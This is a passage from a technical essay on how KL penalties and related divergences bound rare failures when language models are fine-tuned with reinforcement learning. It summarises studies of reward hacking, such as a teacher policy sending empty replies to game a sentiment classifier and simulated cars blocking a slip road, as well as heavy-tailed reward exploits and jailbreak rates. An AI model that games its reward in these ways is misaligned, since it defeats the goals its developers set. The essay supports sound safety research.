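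A better bound exists when the reward is either 0 or 1, as for a math problem with a checkable answer. If the reference policy succeeds on a prompt with probability s, then Z(x) is at least s · exp(1/β), so for any positive β, each response is at most 1/s times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A one-in-a-million failure stays at or below two in a million on a problem the reference policy solves half the time, but it could reach one in a thousand on a problem the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts.

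As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy for such a reward approaches the reference policy restricted to its successful responses. At exactly zero, however, every policy that always succeeds is optimal, including one that reaches the right answer only through dangerous responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective at β = 0 does not depend on the base model.

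These bounds describe the exact optimum, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that training a large language model only approximates it. The equation for J implies that if the trained policy's score is e below the maximum, its KL divergence from the optimum is e/β. A shortfall of 0.01 at β = 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.1 nats, and a policy that close to the optimum can still produce rare failures much more often than the optimum does.

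### What a limit on distance allows

Suppose developers know only that the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most k nats. To find the worst failure rate this permits, sort all responses into two groups, dangerous and not dangerous. Merging responses in this way cannot increase the divergence, so if the failure rate goes from p to q,

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ k.

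*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) proves this reduction for a problem with the same mathematics, in which a classifier is applied to data that differ from its training data. It also shows that the largest q satisfying the inequality is attainable, so the limit cannot be improved without more information.

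With p at one in a million, a budget of 0.1 nats allows a failure rate of about 1.2%, 1 nat allows 9.5%, and 10 nats allows 76%. Over a 500-token response, 10 nats is only 0.02 nats per token.

Rare failures can grow this much because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If a failure's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, it becomes 10,000 times more likely. The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, and it is weighted by the new 1% failure rate, so the failures add just 0.092 nats. When the reference policy's failure rate p is very small, a KL budget of k nats permits a failure rate of roughly k/log(1/p). Starting from a much safer reference policy therefore helps little. With a budget of 1 nat, a failure that the reference policy produces once in a billion responses can still reach 5.9%.

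If the reference policy fails with probability p, a policy that always fails can have a KL divergence from it of only log(1/p) nats, or 13.8 nats when p is one in a million. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives log(1/p) as the point beyond which a KL bound is no longer informative. To keep a one-in-a-million failure rate from more than doubling through a KL limit alone, developers would have to set the limit at about 0.0000004 nats.

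The same inequality bounds how much imperfect training can raise the failure rate. Suppose the exact optimum fails once in a million responses. At β = 0.1, a policy that scores 0.01 below the optimum can fail up to 1.2% of the time. At β = 0.01, the same shortfall corresponds to a KL divergence of 1 nat from the optimum, and the policy can fail up to 9.5% of the time.

Training code also has to estimate the divergence from samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which compares the two policies' log-probabilities for each token that the new policy generates. A dangerous response adds nothing to the estimate until the new policy generates it during training.

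A ceiling on the likelihood ratio protects against rare failures much better than a KL penalty does. If no response is more than M times as likely under the new policy as under the reference, then no set of responses is either, so a reference failure rate of p can rise to at most Mp. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this argument to limit copying. The reference is a model trained without access to the protected work, which would reproduce it only by accident. If the released model's likelihood ratio to that reference has a low ceiling, it is also unlikely to reproduce the work.

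Vyas and colleagues prove a similar result for KL divergence, but only when the log-ratio is usually close to its average. Their bound adds δ, the probability that the log-ratio is far from its average, to a multiple of p. If δ is 0.001, the bound cannot certify a failure rate below one in a thousand, however small p is.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, enforce a ceiling M on the ratio at run time by randomly rejecting some of the new policy's proposals, and they choose M using data from the safe policy. They also note that a ceiling on the ratio implies a bound on the KL divergence. The converse is false. With M = 10, the KL divergence is at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats, and the probability of a one-in-a-million failure can rise to at most ten in a million. A KL budget of 2.3 nats alone would let that probability reach 20%.

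Chi-squared divergence lies between the two. It is the average of (likelihood ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, so large ratios count far more than in KL divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the failure rate can change by at most √(χ² · p(1 − p)). Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive the same bound and show that it is exact for increases until the failure rate reaches 100%. They define the divergence as half the usual one, so their formula has an extra factor of 2 under the square root.

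The table shows the highest failure rate that each limit permits, first for a rare failure and then for a common one.

| Limit on the new policy | Starting from 1 per million | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 2 | 2 per million | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 10 per million | 50% |
| Exact optimum, R = 1, β = 1 | 2.7 per million | 13.6% |
| Exact optimum, R = 1, β = 0.1 | 22,000 per million | no limit |
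| Exact optimum, R = 1, β = 0.04 | no limit | no limit |
| Chi-squared at most 0.1 | 317 per million | 11.9% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 1,001 per million | 26.8% |
| KL at most 0.1 nats | 12,000 per million | 17.3% |
| KL at most 1 nat | 95,000 per million | 56% |
| KL at most 10 nats | 763,000 per million | no limit |

A KL budget of 0.1 nats and a chi-squared limit of 0.1 give fairly similar protection against the common failure, but the KL budget permits nearly forty times as many rare failures as the chi-squared limit. Only a ceiling on the likelihood ratio, set directly or through a large β, keeps a rare failure within a small multiple of its original rate.

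### Training on answers that a program can check

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula for the optimum to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The paper assumes that every response follows one of a finite number of "token paths", and that the path determines both the probability of success and the probability of a safe response. Training then changes only how often the model takes each path.

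Under this assumption, the change in safety depends on how strongly safety and success are correlated in the reference policy. Let w be exp(success probability/β) for a path. Cho and colleagues prove that the safety rate changes by at most the covariance of safety with w, divided by the average of w, and their proof gives equality at the exact optimum. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, so if successful paths are no less safe than unsuccessful ones, the optimum is no less safe than the reference policy.

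For example, suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly half the time, and 10% of its responses are unsafe. If correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to be unsafe, training leaves the unsafe share at 10% for any β. But if 16% of correct responses and 4% of incorrect ones are unsafe, the unsafe share at the optimum is 12.8% for β = 1 and almost exactly 16% for β = 0.1. Reducing β further barely changes the share, because the policy already answers correctly almost every time.

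Cho and colleagues call the favourable case independence of safety and success, and suggest that a well-designed reward can achieve it, for instance by being zero outside the target task. The formula supports this for an exact optimum, because it leaves the reference policy's probabilities unchanged if every response to a harmful request earns zero. But training a real network on mathematics can still change its answers to harmful requests, as with emergent misalignment.

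For prompts where independence fails, the change in safety is provably at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which can be large even when the KL divergence is small. The proof uses only the fact that safety scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bound omits a factor of p(1 − p) under the square root, where p is the reference policy's probability of failure. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the bound allows safety to change by 100 percentage points. Including the factor would reduce this to 0.1 points for a failure that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy.

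The researchers then gave several Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, both before and after training, and used a classifier to decide whether the responses were harmful. On average, RLVR reduced the harmfulness rate by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). Two models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, had a harmfulness rate 24.75 percentage points higher than their starting model's.

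The effect of RLVR varied widely between models. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five collections, four of the six RLVR models became more harmful. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The average fell because of two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had far more room to improve than the other starting models. It gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the prompts before training, and the two models trained from it did so for 52.6% and 38.0%.

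Both supervised models started from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the largest RLVR model, and they reached 27.5% and 50.3% on BeaverTails. This is good evidence that RLVR did less damage than those two training runs, but weaker evidence about supervised fine-tuning in general, because other groups built the supervised models with their own data. A test of 1,418 prompts also can't establish that failures are as rare as one in a million responses.

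The KL penalty probably does not explain the result. For the models they trained themselves, Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 at the 7-billion-parameter size and 0.001 at the 32-billion-parameter size. With a reward between 0 and 1, the exp(R/β) bound is then at least exp(1,000), which is too large to rule anything out. A more plausible cause is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that such training tends to reach solutions close in KL divergence to the original model, and that models that moved less also forgot less. This tendency is useful, but it results from how training proceeds and puts no proven limit on the distance.

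### A KL penalty compared with other fine-tuning objectives

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on the same task and model, with the same optimisation settings. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and another added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. They trained the models on harmless material, including school mathematics problems and legal questions, then used five kinds of jailbreak prompt to try to make them answer harmful requests. They also used questionnaires to check whether the models had begun to show traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

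On the questionnaires, supervised fine-tuning produced a clear shift towards these traits at the largest training budgets (400,000 to 800,000 tokens), while models trained with the KL penalty showed no statistically significant shift at any budget. The researchers also report that vulnerability to jailbreaks grew more slowly with the penalty than without it.

The average jailbreak results are less favourable for the KL penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on the mathematics problems, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty, the highest rate of the six objectives, and 8.5% of the time with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On the other three datasets, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point. These figures are averages over all training budgets, so the penalty could still have an advantage at the largest ones, but they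 are not evidence that a small KL penalty generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) had the lowest attack rate on the mathematics problems, at 6.8%. ORPO combines supervised training with comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. Here the comparisons included safe and unsafe responses, which gave it direct information about safety that the KL penalty did not have. But at 800,000 tokens ORPO solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.

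The contrast between the questionnaires and the jailbreaks is consistent with how a KL penalty works. Because the penalty applies to average divergence, it can keep a model's usual behaviour stable while allowing large changes in responses that the model rarely gives. The choice of prompts used to calculate the penalty also matters. Azarbal and colleagues used safety prompts, but a penalty calculated on mathematics problems does not directly limit how the model answers a jailbreak.

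### Unsafe habits that the penalty preserves

A KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference policy whether or not the reference is safe. At the optimum, it limits decreases in a response's probability as well as increases. Since Z(x) is at most exp(R/β), no response's probability can fall by more than a factor of exp(R/β), so a failure rate of p cannot fall below p · exp(−R/β). If the reference policy fails 5% of the time and R and β are both 1, the optimal policy still fails at least 1.8% of the time, even if every failure gets the lowest possible reward.

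Developers therefore cannot choose one β that both removes common failures and protects against rare ones. For training to be able to reduce a 5% failure rate to one in a million, exp(R/β) must be at least 50,000, which means a β of about 0.092 or less when R = 1. But the same factor would allow a different failure to rise from one in a million responses under the reference policy to 5%, and the reward would have to prevent that increase because the penalty would not.

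In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) analyse the unsafe behaviour that language models learn before safety training. Under their assumptions, a model that imitates its training text well also reproduces the harmful material in it. They also assume, citing earlier experiments, that safety training does not eliminate these harmful responses, and they attribute the problem partly to the standard RLHF objective. They propose a modified objective to make safe responses more likely. It outperformed standard RLHF on two collections of harmful requests without lowering scores on a test of general performance.

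How much a KL penalty contributes to safety depends on the reference policy. The penalty can help preserve the low failure rate of a carefully tested assistant, but if the reference is a model fresh from pretraining, it may preserve the behavior that training is supposed to remove. Even a good reference policy may not be enough if the reward has no upper limit or the reference only imitates a safe agent.

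### How developers set the KL coefficient

According to Lambert, the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust the coefficient β, rather than fixing it. The controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% when the divergence was below. This made training runs easier to compare, because they ended at similar distances from the reference policy. Such a target is a KL budget, so it offers little protection against rare failures.

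Developers later moved to small fixed coefficients. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, a public training codebase, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as typical for RLVR. It also reports a deliberately severe test at β = 1, which it describes as far above common values. But with rewards between 0 and 1, only β = 1 among these settings makes exp(R/β) a useful limit on a one-in-a-million failure.

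Other recent studies use even smaller coefficients, mainly to keep training stable or to preserve knowledge. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to write database queries, with a β of 0.005 that drops to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. Without the penalty, the model's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, meaning it had largely stopped trying varied answers. The early penalty slowed this fall, and accuracy kept improving for longer. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a coefficient of 0.005 moderately slowed a collapse in response length. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(R/β) at β = 0.005 is about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

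*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in training on mathematics. Among the nonzero values, larger ones better preserved what the model had learned from earlier data, while smaller ones gave higher accuracy on coding tests. A developer who judged the runs by coding accuracy alone would therefore choose a weaker penalty without measuring its effect on rare failures. Prinster and colleagues observe that developers usually set such limits by tuning, even though they want to control the level of risk.

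Many developers now omit the penalty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as optional in RLVR, and Lambert names GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples of models trained without it. Lambert's group considered a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0).

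Lambert gives two reasons for the change. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In long tasks with many tool calls, the more urgent problem is that the policy being trained drifts from the slightly older copy that generated its training data. Newer methods limit that drift by ignoring updates from tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. This keeps each update small, but the limit moves with the policy, so many small updates can add up to a large departure from the original model. Developers who train this way and want to rely on the original model's safety record have to measure how far the finished model has moved.

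## Conditions under which KL-based guarantees fail, and proposed repairs

A limit on KL divergence can fail even when developers measure the divergence accurately. This happens when rewards or harms have no maximum, when the reference policy only imitates the policy that developers trust, or when a task has so many steps that small changes to each action add up. Researchers have proposed a repair for each problem, though one repair exists only in theory.

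### Heavy-tailed rewards

The proxy reward for a response is its true value plus an error. A KL penalty is meant partly to limit the damage from these errors by keeping the policy close to responses that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty cannot limit this damage if the errors make the reward heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for power laws but not for normal distributions.

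If a reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the reference policy, then for any target average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy beats the target within the budget. With a light-tailed reward, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

Suppose the reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1, so it exceeds a million once in a trillion responses. A new policy raises that probability to 0.00001 by making all of those responses more likely in the same proportion. This raises the average reward by at least 10. The KL divergence is 0.00001 × log(10,000,000), less a small correction for the responses that became less likely, or about 0.00015 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a billion to 0.00000001 in the same way also adds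 at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0000002 nats. If the reward instead exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ, which is a light tail, any policy that raised the average by 10 would have a KL divergence of at least about 7.6 nats.

Raising β does not help, because even at β = 1,000, far above any coefficient in normal use, the penalty on the first of these policies is only 0.15. The formula for the optimal policy also does not apply when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is then infinite and the objective has no maximum.

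Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value of responses is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit as their KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero. The true value of these policies' responses approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's.

A small KL divergence still limits bounded harms. The first policy in the example changes only one response in 100,000, so a harm measured from 0 to 1 can rise by at most 0.00001 on average. More generally, a divergence of k nats can raise the average of such a harm by at most √(k/2), which is 0.0087 at 0.00015 nats. However, a small divergence does not guarantee that a higher proxy reward means a higher true value, and it does not by itself limit harms that have no maximum, such as financial losses. If losses had the same t⁻² tail, a divergence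 of 0.00015 nats could add 10 to the average loss.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a plain KL penalty the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, so the true value could grow too. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL cap. A policy at its cap can make its rare exploits more extreme with almost no increase in KL, and it can offset that increase by giving up quality in its ordinary responses.

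### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed and therefore light-tailed, but an outlier among Starling's scores for random tokens made it unclear whether those scores were light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, while its average reward would rise by 0.026.

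Newer reward models look similar on ordinary text. *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with occasional low outliers, which pose no problem for this theorem. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) applied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics. The top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve closely in all nine further cases examined, though the rest of the distribution was often irregular.

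These samples are weak evidence about responses too rare to appear in them. Tail estimates are also unreliable, as *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) argues. The usual method fits a shape parameter to the scores above a high threshold, and a positive value indicates a heavy tail. By the standard formula, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 when the true value is zero and 100 scores lie above the threshold, so an estimate of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. Lowering the threshold supplies more scores, but the added scores come from the body of the distribution and bias the result, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes for a related estimator.

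Reinforcement learning also searches for high rewards instead of sampling at random. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to attack the same Skywork reward model, which received token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The Skywork reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose at first and then fell. This shows that a reward model can look well behaved on ordinary text and still have extreme errors that an optimiser can find, although it does not show that the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, as the theorem requires.

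A light tail does not by itself make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no maximum, then true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weight β approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice, because earlier experiments found that optimising a reward model too hard reduces true quality, even though open reward models appear light-tailed.

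*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers evidence of this dependence. The researchers scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses usually had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had more widely spread scores, so they could make up most of the highest-scoring responses. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then about 64% of the responses scoring above 2 are correct, but only about 1% of those scoring above 6 are.

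### Bounded rewards and stronger penalties

The simplest repair for heavy tails is to clip the reward, which is also the remedy for an unbounded performance term under a fixed weight. With a ceiling of 10 in the t⁻² example, moving a probability of 0.00001 into the tail adds at most 0.0001 to the average reward. A bounded reward also restores the exp(R/β) limit on how much more likely a response can become.

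Clipping the reward can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping them removes any incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping works better when the extreme values are mistakes in the proxy. Researchers training reinforcement learning agents on Atari games have long clipped score changes to between −1 and 1 as standard practice.

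Another option is to keep the reward and replace the KL penalty with one based on a Rényi divergence. The Rényi family includes KL divergence at order 1. At order 2, the divergence equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and higher orders penalise large likelihood ratios more heavily. The policy that gained at least 10 with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so even a loose chi-squared limit would exclude it.

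Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward, provided the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as t⁻². Their bound stays above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it doesn't show that a small divergence allows only a small gain.

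One experiment compared Rényi penalties with a KL penalty on a reward made artificially heavy-tailed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on a small reward model's scores, raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with their signs kept, and a stronger reward model judged the results. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. But the penalty weight β was 1 in every run, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence at these orders is at least as large as the KL divergence and never falls as the order increases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

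### A reference policy that only imitates

Developers would ideally keep a policy close to the behaviour of people they trust, but in practice the reference is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third must be close to each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and an imitator takes it 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks accurate. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the new policy sometimes takes that action.

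This gap is hard to avoid because a good imitator has to allow for behaviour it has not seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that uses every computable model of the person. It starts by giving each model a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the model's program in bits, and updates the weights as it observes the person.

For each model of the person, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximum reward. Describing the event and the reward-seeking behaviour makes its program longer by, say, 100 bits. The two models make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can change their relative weights. The imitator therefore keeps giving the reward-seeking model at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original. Once the event occurs, a new policy can switch to reward-seeking while adding at most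 100 bits, or about 69 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator.

The theorem generalises this argument. After any unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a bound. This bound depends on how simply a program can describe the event, the reward and a technical quantity in the proof, but not on how long the policy runs afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. If nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, as they assume, only a fairly tight KL budget can prevent it.

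No real language model is this ideal imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment. The reference policy was Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. The new policy played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student, and was rewarded when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers built the KL limit into the policy's architecture, allowing a total of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

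With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student responded with empty replies too, and the classifier scored each of these a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. It spent most of its budget on the first few turns. After those turns, the text contained a pattern of empty replies, which Mixtral predicted would continue. With 10 nats, the policy moved towards the same behaviour, but with only moderate success.

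GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the less optimised teacher each time:

| Comparison | Transcript judged better | Transcript judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

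The margins of error were between about two and five percentage points. These results alone do not show that imitation was the problem, because budgets of 10 and 20 nats allow large changes even from a perfect reference. Cohen and colleagues add a plausibility argument that it was. A policy must diverge from the reference by at least 10 nats to always do something that the reference does in about one conversation in 22,000. They doubt that real teachers stay silent for an entire conversation even that often. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, but they did not measure how often real teachers stay silent.

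The experiment gives firmer evidence that a low KL divergence per token can be misleading. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average was lower still, yet empty replies were about as frequent under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat budget. Switching to a simple behaviour adds to the KL divergence only once, and a longer conversation leaves more time to benefit from the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence. At 0.04 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens would have a total budget of 4,000 nats.

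### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

As a repair, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives an action no more probability than the trusted person does. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, if one model predicts action A with probability 90% and B with 10%, and another predicts 70% and 30%, the imitator gives A 70% and B 10%. The remaining 20% is the probability that it asks a person for help.

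If the threshold for including models is low enough, then with high probability the set always contains the correct model. The imitator's probabilities are then never higher than the person's, so a policy diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person. Any KL limit measured against the imitator therefore also holds against the person. In particular, an action that the person would never take keeps a probability of zero.

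An earlier result shows that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so it asks less and less often. But nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since every model in the group might miss the same possibility. The method also limits how far a system can improve on human behaviour, and a person must remain available to answer its questions.

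### Small changes in long tasks

Even with a perfect reference policy, a limit on the average change per action can permit a large change in outcomes. Suppose a controller has a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal mistake at each step, and training raises this to one in 10,000. The KL divergence is only 0.00014 nats per step. But over 10,000 steps, the chance of a fatal mistake rises from 9.5% to 63%. Adding up the divergence until the task ends gives about 0.9 nats, which reflects the change much better.

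*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers penalties on the average divergence between two policies' action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared penalties. It proves that for any such penalty, at any strength, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The proof fixes the penalty first, then makes the task long enough for small changes per step to have a large effect.

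They propose comparing how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. These frequencies, with later steps discounted, form a policy's occupancy measure. Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let ΔV and ΔU be the gains in average true and proxy reward over the reference policy, σ_V and σ_U the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. Then

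ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

To prove this, divide each reward by its standard deviation and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and its variance under the reference policy is 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the remainder's average to at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any larger gain in the proxy must therefore come with a gain in the true reward.

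For example, if r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6. If the proxy rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward could fall.

Multiplying the bracket by σ_U gives an objective for training: maximise the proxy reward minus a weight times √χ², where

weight = σ_U · √(1 − r²).

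With σ_U = 1, the weight is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99. The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot have a lower true reward than the reference. But the bound may never rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound cannot guarantee the improvement.

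They tested the method in several environments. In one, a controller gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. In another, automated cars join a motorway, and the proxy is average speed instead of commuting time. The cars can exploit this by stopping on the slip road, which keeps the motorway clear while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. In the RLHF test, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best weight for each penalty.

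| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | same as on actions |
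| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | not tested |

Occupancy penalties had the clearest advantage in the glucose task. A policy there can give slightly less insulin at each step and gradually move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Neither action penalty improved on the reference policy. In the traffic task, action penalties worked almost as well as occupancy penalties.

For a chatbot that gives one response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because the whole response is a single action. The RLHF test therefore compares only KL with chi-squared. Their best results were close, but the chi-squared penalty was easier to tune. Its median was above the reference policy's at every weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty's was above it only at 0.025 and 0.08. At the best KL weight, one of the five runs collapsed, winning 12% of comparisons with the reference policy.

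The guarantee doesn't fully cover these experiments. Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence exactly in a large task, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimated the likelihood ratios from its output. To keep training stable, they limited the size of the penalty and discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². The largest ratios contribute most to χ², so discarding them can hide the rare departures that must be counted for the guarantee to hold.

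### What developers need to know about the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, rather than calculating the weight from a measured r. Developers who have only the proxy cannot compare weights by true reward.

To certify any improvement over the reference policy with this method, developers need evidence that r is above zero. Developers who do not know r might set it to zero out of caution, which gives the largest weight, σ_U. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also shows that the proxy can never gain more than σ_U · √χ², so with that weight no policy can score above the reference policy.

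That evidence must come from trusted judgements of the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, r is at least 0.9 and the weight is at most 0.44 σ_U.

Rare catastrophes can make the measured correlation badly misleading. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1 and equals the true reward, except that one response in a million causes a loss of 10,000 that the proxy omits. In 99% of samples of 10,000 responses, no such loss appears, so the measured correlation is 1 and the formula gives a weight of zero. The actual correlation is about 0.1, and the correct weight is 0.995. The formula is much safer for tuning ordinary performance than for controlling a harm that developers have never observed.

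### Worst-case guarantees for learned rewards

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) examines what low average error guarantees, a weaker condition than low squared error. It calls a training data distribution safe if every reward model with sufficiently small average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. This is a worst-case definition, because a single bad reward model makes the distribution unsafe even if training would rarely produce that model.

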